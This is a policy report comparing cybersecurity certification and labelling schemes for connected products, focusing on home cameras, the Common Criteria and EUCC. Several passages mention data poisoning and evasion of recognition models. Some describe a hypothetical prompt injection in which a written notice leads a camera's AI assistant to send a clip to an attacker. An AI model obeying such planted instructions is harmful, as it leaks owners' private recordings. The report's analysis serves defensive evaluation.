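In Telangana Today's *India bars sale of non-certified imported CCTVs from April 1* (2026), a Delhi traders' association put the price rise at 15 to 20 per cent and blamed it on certification and the import ban together. A company director warned that Indian manufacturers would have to expand to avoid shortages. An unnamed official replied that the order did not affect any manufacturer in India. That may have been true of the larger manufacturers, but it is hard to reconcile with the small firms' reliance on Chinese parts.

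The government justifies the rule on security grounds, citing the need to document where components come from and to test for flaws that would allow unauthorised remote access. Worries about espionage predate the rule. In March 2021 the government acknowledged concerns that cameras were sending footage to servers abroad.

Business Standard's *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (2026) reports that Chinese companies had about a third of the market before April and that certification has "effectively blocked" them. By August, eight Indian makers held approvals for more than 196 models, and manufacturers had moved their chip purchases to Taiwan, South Korea, the US and Singapore. Krishnan (2026), in *Blocking with One Hand, Incentivizing with the Other*, gives Indian companies 80 per cent of the market in 2025, which would mean the Chinese firms had a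 smaller share to lose. Krishnan sees the policy as equally about national security and promoting Indian industry, since the government also favours Indian suppliers in its own tenders.

These motives can coexist, but the number of Chinese companies that left the market does not show how secure the remaining cameras are. In November 2026, Singh's *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In 'Made In India' CCTV Cameras* reported an intelligence warning about Chinese processors and firmware in cameras sold under Indian brands. Singh does not say whether those cameras had passed the new tests.

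Many security cameras on sale in India were probably never sent to a laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Amazon, Flipkart review CCTV camera listings on selling platforms in India* (2026) cites a report on roughly 770 listings for internet-connected security cameras on Amazon and Flipkart. More than 700 were for models missing from the BIS database of approved products. The two companies were reviewing the listings six months after the last exemption ended.

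### Connected medical devices in the US

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that an attacker could exploit. An insulin pump with a phone app would normally qualify, but the home camera would not unless its maker sold it for a medical purpose such as detecting seizures.

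The maker must send the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure, and must supply updates on a regular cycle for most known problems and as soon as possible for critical ones. The FDA counts the maker's update servers as related systems, so its review extends beyond the device. An FDA reviewer can ask how the company protects the server that sends updates, whereas an Indian laboratory checks only that a camera accepts genuine ones.

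The FDA's guidance on medical device cybersecurity, reissued in June 2025, calls for a threat model, diagrams of the whole system, and results from several types of testing, including tests with malformed input and searches for built-in passwords. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the reviewer that its own approach is adequate.

For penetration testing, in which specialists attack the device as an intruder would, the FDA wants a report that identifies the testers and says how independent they were of the developers. The report should also state what they were allowed to attack, how long they spent, which methods they used and what they found. If the company left a problem unfixed, it should explain why. These details help a reviewer judge whether the testing was serious. For example, two days of automated scanning by the team that wrote the software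 would look like weak evidence of security, even if it found nothing.

Section 524B does not mention AI, but its general wording covers AI functions in a connected device. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, evasion, model theft and data leakage as threats. In it, the FDA asks makers to explain how their security testing suits the risks of their particular model. The company therefore chooses the tests, which is perhaps unavoidable while the methods are still developing, and the reviewer needs enough expertise to spot a poor choice. Still, the FDA draft asks makers to address poisoning before sale, which the Indian test list does not.

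The FDA can decline to start its review if the cybersecurity documents are missing. It can also pause a review to ask for more information, and for the most common type of application the company then has 180 days to respond. If the evidence is still inadequate, the FDA can refuse permission, and the company cannot legally sell the device in the US. The FDA may refuse because the company has failed to show that the device is secure, even if nobody has found a way to break into it. The company can do more work and apply again.

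### Network equipment in China

Under China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, critical network equipment and dedicated security products cannot be sold until a qualified institution has either certified them or tested them and found that they meet the mandatory national standards. The maker may choose either route, but its own declaration of compliance is not enough.

The government publishes a catalogue of the products covered. The 2023 edition lists four types of critical equipment (routers, switches, rack servers and the programmable controllers that run industrial machinery) and 34 types of security product, such as firewalls and intrusion detection systems. Critical equipment is covered only if it exceeds certain performance thresholds. For routers, the threshold is a throughput of 12 terabits per second, far more than any home router can handle.

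Home cameras are not in the catalogue, so this law does not require testing them before sale, and China's security label for consumer products is voluntary. China concentrates its laboratory testing on equipment whose failure could disrupt a whole network, while India tests cheap home cameras because of what they can record.

### Vehicles under UN Regulation 155

Countries that apply UN Regulation 155, including EU members and Japan, examine the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. An approval authority first assesses the company's cybersecurity management system, which covers how it identifies risks, tests its designs and responds to attacks throughout a vehicle's life. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years. Without it, the manufacturer cannot get cybersecurity approval for any new vehicle type.

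For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then submits its risk assessment and describes the protections it has built in. The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the protections exist and work. It does not have to repeat all the manufacturer's tests. In the EU, the regulation has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

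Vehicle makers depend on long chains of suppliers and keep changing software for years after the first sale, so an authority can learn little about the next version by inspecting one car. Approving the company's management system lets the authority keep supervising the company, which must report at least once a year on the attacks it has seen and whether its protections still work. If the reports are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, which puts the company's future approvals at risk. India's procedure for cameras involves closer scrutiny of source code than vehicle approval does, but it covers the maker's processes mainly as they relate to one camera design.

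## Voluntary certification of ICT products under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of ICT products, such as smart cards, network switches and operating systems. North American and European governments wrote them in the 1990s to replace separate national rules, and ISO and IEC also publish them as a standard.

In May 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision obtained a certificate for its iDS-2CD7x series, network cameras that can detect faces and unattended baggage. Hikvision (2026) called the certificate the first for a CCTV camera under the EU's version of the scheme. The main evaluation documents are public, so this camera is a useful example of the procedure.

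### From security target to certificate

The maker begins by writing a security target, which names the product and version and states which parts are the target of evaluation. It also lists the threats the product should resist, the security functions that resist them, and assumptions about the product's surroundings, such as that only trusted staff can reach the device. The evaluators judge the product against this document, so the certificate covers only the threats the maker listed.

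A protection profile can limit this freedom. It is a template for one type of product, such as a passport chip, and sets the minimum threats and functions that a security target must include. Government agencies, large customers and industry groups write most profiles. *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22 Security Target* (Zhu, 2026) claims conformity with no protection profile, so Hikvision chose the threats, functions and boundary itself. It still had to defend its choices to reviewers, and six of the seven revisions it made to the document between March 2025 and April 2026 responded to their comments.

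The maker then pays a laboratory licensed by a national authority to examine the product. Hikvision used Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity Europe in Amsterdam. *EUCC Certification Report Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22* (Smithson, 2026) reports that the laboratory reviewed the design documents, user guidance and development process. The laboratory repeated seven of Hikvision's own tests, added nine functional tests, and carried out three penetration tests, which found no exploitable vulnerability.

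The laboratory tested one model, although the certificate covers dozens. According to the security target, all the models have the same processor, and their hardware differences do not affect security. But the series uses two firmware files, one of which is for models that read number plates, and the laboratory did not test any of those models.

Finally, a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue the certificate. In this case, the certification body was TrustCB, a Dutch company licensed by the national authority. The certificate, the security target and a 16-page report are public, but the laboratory's full technical report is confidential. Buyers can still see more than they usually can after a type examination under the CRA.

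### Assurance levels and vulnerability analysis

Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. Each level specifies the evidence the maker must supply and the checks the evaluators must carry out. EAL2 requires a basic account of the design, EAL4 adds source code, and EAL7 requires formal, mathematical descriptions of the design. Countries in the international recognition arrangement generally accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, unless the evaluation followed a jointly written protection profile.

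The security target specifies a product's security functions separately from its evaluation assurance level (EAL), so a higher level does not mean more functions. A program that only erases files could go through an EAL4 evaluation, while a firewall with fifty security functions might stop at EAL2.

The Hikvision camera is certified at EAL3, with an added requirement for procedures to handle reports of flaws. India's compulsory camera tests require evaluators to see the source code, but EAL3 does not, so voluntary certification does not always involve a deeper examination than compulsory testing.

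A separate scale, AVA_VAN, indicates how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities and how capable an attacker the product must resist. The points in this table measure the effort an attack takes.

| Level | How evaluators search | Successful attacks that fail the product | Normally part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources | 0–9 points | EAL1 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Public sources and the maker's design documents | 0–9 points | EAL2, EAL3 |
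| AVA_VAN.3 | Also academic research, with closer study of suspicious areas | 0–13 points | EAL4 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | A planned, systematic analysis | 0–19 points | EAL5 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | A planned, systematic analysis | 0–24 points | EAL6, EAL7 |

A maker can combine a moderate EAL with a high AVA_VAN level. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) includes secure chips from NXP, a Dutch semiconductor company, at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5. Attackers can buy such chips and take their time attacking them, so resistance to attack matters more than formal design documents. Comparing only EALs would put these chips one step above the Hikvision camera, which has AVA_VAN.2, and miss that the laboratory assumed a far more capable attacker for the chips.

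Under the search rules, evaluators at the two lowest levels must know the flaws described in security bulletins and mailing lists, but not those in particular conference papers or university theses. Researchers publish much of their work on misleading or poisoning AI models in such papers. An evaluator at AVA_VAN.2 could therefore follow the rules and miss a well-documented attack on a recognition model, even if the model were part of the target.

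### Scoring an attack on the home camera

Evaluators who find a way into a product must then decide whether it counts against the certificate. The Common Criteria's official manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), requires them to award points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack needs. A higher total means a harder attack.

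Suppose evaluators discover that a malformed message makes the home camera's video service run an attacker's code. A specialist took six weeks to find the flaw and write a working attack, using firmware from the maker's website, one camera from a shop and free software. To use the attack, someone needs a few minutes on the owner's wifi.

| Factor | Range in the manual | This attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
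| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | Six weeks | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few individuals) | Public | 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (at least a month, or 100 samples) | Less than a day, one sample | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several kinds of custom equipment) | Standard | 0 |
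| Total | | | 14 |

The attack scores 14 points, so the camera fails at AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. It passes at AVA_VAN.3 by one point, even though the evaluators know a working attack. If the specialist had needed only four weeks, the score for time would have been 4 points instead of 7. The total of 11 would then have failed the camera at AVA_VAN.3 as well, because a single attack below the threshold is enough to fail the evaluation.

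At AVA_VAN.2, the evaluators would not have to report this attack. FMV, the Swedish defence agency that houses the country's certification body, tells evaluators at that level to report remaining vulnerabilities only from the next category up, 10 to 13 points. The maker may still have a problem under the CRA, because it now knows of a vulnerability that may count as exploitable.

The attack in the manual's own example is much easier. Users of a terminal choose a code of at least four digits, with no digit repeated. Four digits allow 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, or 5,026 after removing the 14 simple sequences such as 3456. The terminal permits 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs no skill and about 42 hours to make the 2,513 guesses required on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point, so a product vulnerable to it fails at every level.

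These numbers are conventions, and the manual acknowledges that nobody has proved them mathematically. Certification authorities may adjust them for particular technologies. The manual also warns that several flaws with high individual scores may be easier to exploit in combination.

A more serious weakness for connected products is that the total combines the effort of developing an attack with that of repeating it. Once the specialist has written the code, someone else can run it on another camera within minutes, and none of the five factors depends on how many cameras are at risk. Smart card evaluators use a different table, which scores identifying an attack separately from exploiting it. *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips, compares the two tables. It describes the scaling of attacks on connected devices as "catastrophic"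 and remote attacks on them as much more important than physical ones.

### When an AI tool supplies the expertise

The manual already states that an attacker may need little expertise if other people have written an attack tool and distributed it freely. An AI tool that finds flaws and writes the code to exploit them would fit that description.

If a publicly available tool lets an untrained person carry out the attack on the home camera, the expertise score falls from 6 to 0 and the total from 14 to 8, so the camera fails at every level. If the user still has to be familiar with how such products behave, expertise scores 3 and the total is 11, so the camera fails from AVA_VAN.3 upwards. The tool would probably also save time. If it cut the attack from six weeks to a few days, the time score would fall from 7 to 1 and the untrained attacker's total to 2.

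The manual also classes sophisticated software as "bespoke" equipment, worth 7 points, if the public cannot readily get it. An AI tool that its developer offers only to selected customers would arguably qualify. The untrained attacker's total would then be 15 with the original six weeks, and the camera could pass at AVA_VAN.3. If the developer released the tool to everyone, the total would drop to 8 without any change to the camera.

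Physical attacks on chips should keep more of their points, because they can require expensive laboratory equipment and many samples. In the general table, AI could remove at most 8 points by supplying expertise alone. Laboratories can also use the same tools to find a flaw before certification, and the maker can then correct it. But the score reflects the tools available at the time of evaluation. Smithson's report advises customers to decide for themselves when they need a reassessment, because attack methods will develop.

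### The EU's version, EUCC

The European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme, or EUCC, replaced an agreement under which national bodies recognised one another's certificates. It opened on 27 February 2025, according to *Introducing EUCC* by Thales, a French company that makes smart cards. France's cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks later, one of them to Thales.

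Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, EUCC certificates have one of two levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" for AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. The AVA_VAN component therefore determines the level, whatever the EAL. The "high" level is broad. A home camera vulnerable to the 14-point attack could still get a "high" certificate at AVA_VAN.3, while a camera certified at AVA_VAN.5 would have to resist attacks worth up to 24 points.

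Manufacturers cannot assess their own products under EUCC. A certificate lasts up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees, although patches can complicate certification well before then. ENISA's *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x* (2026) records a certificate at the "substantial" level that is valid for the full five years.

On 24 October 2026, ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Certificates* had 112 entries, at least one of them for a protection profile rather than a product. Most of the recent entries are for chips, smart cards and electronic travel documents. Others are for smart-meter gateways, wifi equipment for businesses and a terminal for health insurance cards.

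This is a small number compared with the thousands of connected products on sale. Smart card makers have good reason to pay for a thorough examination at the start because many cards are hard or impossible to update. A home camera maker can correct flaws later, would have to certify new models often, and sells to people who rarely ask for a certificate. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* notes that an amendment in December 2025 revised the rules for certifying a whole product series. This may make the scheme more practical for companies with large ranges.

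Authorities are still working out how to supervise the laboratories. European Accreditation's *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482* announced a meeting in April 2026 because national accreditation bodies had had several problems over the previous two years, particularly in defining what a laboratory is competent to evaluate. If one country accredits laboratories more loosely than another, evaluations for the same EUCC level could be less thorough there.

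### The Cybersecurity Act and the stalled cloud scheme

EUCC is based on the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which gave ENISA a permanent mandate and created a framework for EU-wide certification. The Commission asks ENISA to draft a scheme for a type of product, service or process, then adopts the result as law. Certificates are valid in every member state. The act provides for three levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high". A scheme may let makers assess their own products at the basic level, but EUCC uses only the two higher levels.

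The framework has moved slowly. Its first scheme, EUCC, was adopted in 2024. When the European Commission described its plans to revise the act, it listed two more schemes in development, for digital identity wallets and managed security services. Work on schemes for cloud services and 5G networks had stopped, but the Commission expected it to resume.

The cloud scheme stalled in a political dispute over sovereignty requirements. ENISA's 2020 draft dealt mainly with technical and organisational security. Later drafts would have required providers certified at the highest level to have their headquarters in the EU and protection from foreign laws. France supported these requirements because American authorities can order American companies to hand over data, even data stored in Europe. The Netherlands and several other countries feared that the rules would shut out the leading cloud providers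 and raise prices. A 2024 draft dropped the requirements, which angered some European cloud companies, and the member states still did not agree.

Both sides had a reasonable point. A technically secure service may still have to obey a foreign court, but a laboratory cannot test for that. Including it in a security certificate also mixes a judgement about the supplier with one about the service. The Commission now wants to handle such risks in separate legislation, including a planned Cloud and AI Development Act, so that the cloud scheme can return to technical matters. For now, the EU has no certification scheme for the type of service that the home camera's AI assistant runs on.

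### The proposal of 20 January 2026

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace the 2019 act. It lists the "stalled implementation" of the certification framework as one of four problems to solve. ENISA would normally have one year to draft a scheme after the Commission requests one, and would then maintain it. ENISA would charge fees for some of this work. If no suitable standard existed, it could write the technical specifications itself.

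Under the proposal, organisations could also have their overall security (which the Commission calls "cyber posture") certified and use the certificate as evidence that they comply with EU law. This would suit a hospital or an energy company more than a camera buyer, because the certificate would cover how an organisation protects itself, not the products it sells. Certification would remain voluntary.

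Another part deals with suppliers that the EU considers high-risk because of their home country or the people who control them. Mobile operators would have to phase out such suppliers, and certification bodies could not certify the suppliers' products for 5G networks. EUCC currently has no such exclusion. ENISA's list includes optical network equipment from the Chinese company ZTE, and an earlier copy of the list includes Huawei routers. Whether the rule affected ZTE or Huawei would depend on which countries and suppliers the EU designated.

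Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have an equal say on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*. On 5 February, Parliament asked the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, for its opinion, and the Council did the same on 23 March. The committee supported the proposal's objectives on 29 April by 193 votes to none. Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text before it can replace the 2019 act.

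The European Economic and Social Committee's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) attributes the present framework's weak results to limited uptake, lengthy procedures and a lack of operational clarity. The committee doubts that ENISA's proposed budget will cover all the new tasks, partly because the expected fees depend on how many companies seek certificates. It also wants ENISA to publish clear, comparable information on how secure certified products are. That would help buyers, who now have to read a security target to learn what a certificate covers.

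### What the camera's certificate could leave out

Reading the security target matters because it can exclude a product's AI features from the evaluation. Hikvision's security target, for example, describes face detection, intrusion detection and unattended baggage detection as functional features that "are not security related", and excludes them. This is defensible, because failing to detect a face does not let an attacker log in to the camera. But a shop that bought the camera to detect intruders would probably consider it a security failure if a patterned jacket kept the camera from detecting someone.

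The document also assumes that the camera is on an isolated network, that its users are trustworthy, and that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to that network. The camera's management page and video stream must be unreachable from the internet, and several services must stay off, including email, file transfer and the camera's connection to an outside platform. A company with its own network engineers could meet these conditions, but a household could not easily do so. Meeting them would also disable the invented home camera's AI assistant.

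It would be cheaper for the maker of the home camera to buy a secure chip that already has an EUCC certificate at the "high" assurance level, use it to store the camera's cryptographic keys, and advertise the camera as containing certified security. The claim would be true, and the chip would make it harder to steal the keys from a camera someone had taken off the wall, but the buyer would learn almost nothing about the rest of the product.

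| Part of the home camera | Certificate for the secure chip only | Certificate with a scope like Hikvision's |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Outside | Login, encryption, audit logs and startup checks inside |
| Phone app | Outside | Outside |
| Recognition model | Outside | Outside as a function |
| AI assistant | Outside | Outside |
| Automatic updates | Outside | The camera's protection against altered firmware inside; the maker's servers outside |

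Even if a chip keeps a key secret, the key can still be used for the wrong purpose. For example, if a written notice causes the assistant to share a clip, the camera may encrypt the clip with the protected key and send it to the attacker. The chip's evaluators would not have looked for this, because they examined neither the assistant nor the commands it can give.

The maker could ask for a wider target. The Common Criteria allow an evaluation to build on an existing certificate, so a laboratory could accept the chip's result and examine the firmware that uses the chip. Adding the recognition model would require a precise statement of what the model must do under attack, and a way to test whether it does. The cloud assistant is even harder to include, because its provider can replace the language model without notice and the certificate applies only to the version the laboratory examined.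 Each addition raises the cost of the evaluation and the chance of failing it, which gives the maker a reason to leave out the parts it is least sure about.

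## Security labels, and how voluntary schemes become compulsory

Security labels are short public claims on a product's box or sales page, often with a code that the buyer can scan for details. They are meant for people who buy products such as home cameras, few of whom will read a security target to find out what a certificate covers.

Security labels can be pass-or-fail, or they can grade products by stars or levels. Shoppers can understand a pass-or-fail label at a glance, but a maker that barely meets the minimum gets the same mark as one that does far more. Graded labels give makers a reason to exceed the minimum, but they are harder to interpret, because a higher grade may mean that the product meets more requirements, that a more independent tester assessed it, or both.

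### China's three stars

China's graded label took effect on 1 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络安全标识管理办法* (2026) makes participation voluntary and limits the label to products in a government catalogue. The first catalogue, issued on 15 June, covers only internet-connected consumer cameras and excludes cameras for public security.

China's cybersecurity label does not currently cover home wifi routers, though a later catalogue could add them. SESEC's *China's Cybersecurity Label Takes Effect with First Product Catalogue* (2026), from a project that follows Chinese standards for European companies, says the scheme leaves out wifi routers because China already regulates them as critical network equipment. But those rules cover only very large routers, with capacities no home router reaches, so home routers come under neither scheme.

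| Stars | What the camera must achieve | Who tests it |
|---|---|---|
| One | Basic requirements, such as no weak or shared default passwords, a process for fixing flaws, and software updates | The maker's own laboratory or an accredited outside one |
| Two | An advanced level of security for its type | The same, but the maker's laboratory needs national accreditation covering cybersecurity |
| Three | A leading level of security for its type | As for the lower levels, plus a penetration test by a qualified outside laboratory |

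SESEC's *Translation of Implementation Rules and Practice Guide for Consumer Connected Cameras* (2026) contains the detailed rules for cameras, which cover hardware, software, communications, data protection and the maker's security processes. A camera must meet every requirement at a given level, so strong encryption cannot make up for a weak password rule. The guide defines "advanced" and "leading" by fixed requirements, not by comparison with other cameras, so ordinary cameras will eventually qualify for three stars unless the authorities revise the guide as cameras improve.

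Makers can have similar models tested together if the models have the same chip, firmware version, communication module and security settings. The laboratory fully tests one model, then picks 10% of the models at random, rounded up, to check that they are the same. For a family of 24 cameras, it would check three. This is stricter than the Common Criteria evaluation of the Hikvision series, in which the laboratory tested one model out of dozens.

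The maker then sends the China Electronics Standardization Institute the test report and its own declaration of conformity. The institute has ten working days to check that the documents are genuine, accurate and complete. It does not retest the camera, so a one-star label can depend entirely on the maker's own testing.

The label must name the laboratory that did the testing, and a code on it links to the test report, the main results and the maker's declaration. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), by contrast, the test reports for a self-assessed camera stay in a technical file that buyers have no right to see.

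The label is valid for three years. The maker must retest and file again if it changes the chip, the type of operating system or anything else on a list of key parameters. The institute must cancel the filing if the label does not match the camera's actual security, or if the maker stops providing technical support.

Joining the scheme is voluntary, but a company that joins and cheats can end up worse off than one that never applied. A maker that forges a label or uses one in false advertising cannot file any product for a year. If a laboratory fakes results, the institute rejects its reports for the same period. Both may also face penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. SESEC's *Official China Cybersecurity Labeling Measures Issued with Enhanced Enforcement* (2026) notes that the final rules are tougher than the draft. They add the police ministry as a regulator and put violations on a national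 credit record, which could affect a company's other business.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a pass-or-fail label for wireless consumer products such as cameras, smart locks and baby monitors. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, adopted the programme in March 2024. According to the FCC's *Supporting Statement* (2024), the mark will appear with a QR code that links to a public registry. The registry will include details such as how long the maker promises security updates.

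A maker will have to get its product tested by an accredited laboratory, then apply to a label administrator, a private organisation that decides whether the product may carry the mark. In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, an interview by Collins (2026), an official of the programme's lead administrator promises "rigorous testing by third-party labs". But the FCC's 2024 order also allows testing in makers' own laboratories. An outside administrator would still review the application, so this route is stricter than China's one-star procedure.

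When the White House (2025) launched the mark in January 2025, it expected companies to submit products soon and said that Best Buy and Amazon would highlight the labelled ones. UL Solutions, a large American testing company, was the programme's lead administrator, responsible for recommending the standards and test procedures. In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, ordered a review of UL's ties to China, including its testing sites there. UL withdrew as lead administrator on 19 December 2025.

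In its letter, UL mentioned the work it had completed and "other considerations". Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* could not establish whether the review caused the withdrawal. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, had argued that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China. That would have addressed the location of the testing, but not any pressure China might put on UL's business there.

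On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies connected devices, as the new lead administrator. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) says that the government will not fund the alliance's work. The label administrators share the lead administrator's costs, so the money will presumably come from the makers that apply for the label.

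No product can carry the mark yet. In August 2026, the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026) stated that the conditionally approved administrators could not authorise anyone to use the label before being accredited for the programme. Accreditation depends on standards and test procedures that the FCC has not adopted. These were still undecided at the end of October, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FCC hopes that labelled products will reach shops in 2027.

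The FCC is taking comments until 23 December on how the label should work. One dispute is over how often makers should have to renew it. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of stakeholders recommended every five years to limit the burden on makers, while FCC staff prefer every three years because threats change quickly. The staff are also considering more frequent checks after sale for home security cameras, baby monitors and children's products.

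Using the mark also carries legal risk for makers. The FCC declined to create a safe harbour, which would have protected participants from lawsuits if they had met the programme's requirements. If someone hacks a labelled camera, its owner might sue and cite the label as a promise of security. This risk gives makers a reason to take the claim seriously, but it could also persuade a careful company to stay out of the programme.

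### Singapore and Japan

Singapore has run a four-level label since 2020. The first level covers basics such as unique passwords and software updates, and the second adds requirements for how the maker develops the product. For both, the maker supplies evidence and declares that it complies. An outside laboratory analyses the software for the third level and tries to break into the product for the fourth.

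The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's register entry for a camera from the Chinese brand Ezviz, *Ezviz CS-H6c-R105-1J4WF* (2024), lists a label at Level 1, the lowest level, valid for three years. The field for the assessor is blank. A buyer who knows the scheme can tell from the entry that no laboratory had to examine the camera.

Japan's JC-STAR label, which started in 2025, also has four levels. Makers declare their own compliance at the lower two, and the upper two require an outside evaluation. The lowest level applies the same basic criteria to all types of connected product, while higher levels have criteria for particular types. Japan's information-technology agency, IPA, issues the labels.

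Singapore has labelled several hundred products and has agreements to recognise some foreign labels. It treats a German label as equivalent to its Level 2 and a Finnish one as equivalent to Level 3. Such agreements save makers from repeating tests, but they work only if both countries check the same things with similar care. Even without an agreement, a maker may be able to reuse its evidence. China Briefing's *China Cybersecurity Label Explained* (2026), from a consultancy that advises foreign companies, suggests that much of the paperwork for other countries' schemes may be reusable in China, though the maker would still need a Chinese filing.

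### The home camera under the Chinese and US labels

The invented home camera would qualify for China's label because it is a standalone connected camera for consumers. Its maker could test it in its own laboratory and apply for one star. The US programme would also cover the camera, along with its app and the maker's servers. But the US rules exclude "external third-party components that are outside the manufacturer's control", which probably include the language model behind the camera's assistant.

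| Part | China's label | US Cyber Trust Mark, once it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Passwords, startup, ports and software security | Covered |
| Phone app | Relevant to how the owner logs in and manages the camera | Covered |
| Recognition model | No category of its own | Covered as part of the device, but no tests set |
| AI assistant | No category of its own; data protection rules may apply to recordings | The maker's own cloud software covered; the language model probably excluded |
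| Automatic updates | Firmware security and vulnerability management | Covered, including the servers if the camera needs them |

SESEC's outline of the Chinese requirements has no category for AI. A tester doing the three-star penetration test might show the camera a written instruction to share a clip, but could also spend the whole time on network ports and logins. A one-star or two-star camera would not need an outside penetration test.

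A laboratory could test the same attack despite the US exclusion. The language model may misread the notice, but the maker's own software, which is within the programme's scope, decides whether the assistant can send a clip without the owner's approval. A laboratory could therefore fail the camera for sharing the clip without evaluating the model. Whether it does will depend on the test procedures, and a maker could argue that the fault lies in the excluded component.

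Ordinary updates would probably not end the Chinese label early. A new recognition model does not change a camera's chip, communication module or type of operating system. If it also leaves the security settings unchanged, the maker could install it and keep the label, even if the new model were easier to fool.

### When "voluntary" stops being a choice

A scheme can be voluntary in law but hard to avoid if buyers demand it. China Briefing expects large buyers to demand the Chinese label within two to three years, as government purchasers and online shops start to favour labelled products. It cites energy labels as a precedent, but the comparison is weak because China's energy-efficiency label was compulsory for listed appliances from its start in 2005. The forecast is plausible, but it comes from a firm that sells help with such rules, and the label is only five months old.

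Governments can also make a scheme compulsory more directly by buying only certified products, giving certificates legal effect, writing the scheme into law, or requiring certification under a power that lawmakers granted in advance.

### Government purchasing

If a government buys only labelled products, makers that want its business have to join the labelling scheme, though they can still sell unlabelled products to others. In June 2025, a US executive order told procurement officials to prepare rules requiring companies that sell consumer connected devices to the federal government to have the Cyber Trust Mark by 4 January 2027. With a month left, no product can carry the mark, so agencies would have no eligible cameras to buy if they enforced the deadline strictly.

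India has already used its purchasing power in this way, through the separate certificate it requires for cameras that government bodies buy.

Purchasing rules also depend on officials checking what they buy. US agencies already have to follow federal security requirements for connected devices or document a waiver. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026), from Congress's auditors, found that only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met the requirements for device inventories. None had reported a waiver, which could mean that every device complied, though an agency without a complete inventory would have trouble knowing. A label requirement could have the same problem unless purchasing staff refuse unlabelled products.

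### Certificates that help prove compliance

A law can leave certification optional but make it the easiest way to comply. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) could have this effect, because a suitable European certificate can give a product a presumption of conformity.

This presumption will appeal to makers of home cameras mainly if their harmonised standard is late, because certification should cost more than following the standard and assessing their own products.

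Until the European Commission's planned act on EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme, takes effect, a maker with an EUCC certificate cannot be sure how much of the CRA assessment the certificate replaces.

The Cyber Trust Mark has no comparable effect in US law. A maker that earns the mark may be able to use it in court as evidence of care, but without a safe harbour, the court does not have to presume that the product was secure.

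### Laws that adopt a voluntary scheme

Singapore launched its label as a voluntary scheme in October 2020 and made it compulsory for wifi routers the following April. Since then, makers have needed at least Level 1 to sell a home router there. The government chose routers because an attacker who controls one can reach the other devices in the home. The label is still voluntary for most other consumer products, including cameras like the one from Ezviz.

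Singapore has used this power for more than five years, but only to make the lowest level of its scheme compulsory. At Level 1, a maker can rely on its own declaration, so the law doesn't require a laboratory test. The UK also put only part of a voluntary code for connected devices into law. The code had 13 guidelines, and the PSTI Act's security rules cover three of them.

Starting with a voluntary scheme lets officials find out whether the tests work and whether there are enough laboratories before they block any sales. It also gives makers time to fix their products. But the companies that volunteer are likely to be the ones that can most easily meet the requirements, so a smooth voluntary phase may not show how the rest of the market will cope.

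### The EU's power over critical products

The CRA already lets the Commission make certification compulsory for critical products, a short list that includes smart-meter gateways and smart cards. The Commission could require a certificate at the "substantial" level or higher, but only if a suitable EU scheme is available to manufacturers and only after it has assessed the effect on the market.

The Commission has not used this power. German law already requires security certification for smart-meter gateways, which shows how a requirement could work. Germany's cybersecurity agency issued the first certificate in December 2018, and the large-scale rollout had to wait until several makers had certified gateways.

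An EU requirement could cause similar delays if laboratories were short of staff. It would probably disrupt smart card makers less, because they already use the Common Criteria routinely. The CRA classes the home camera as an "important" product, not a critical one, so the Commission would have to add its category to the critical list before it could require a certificate.

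## The cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI in the EU AI Act

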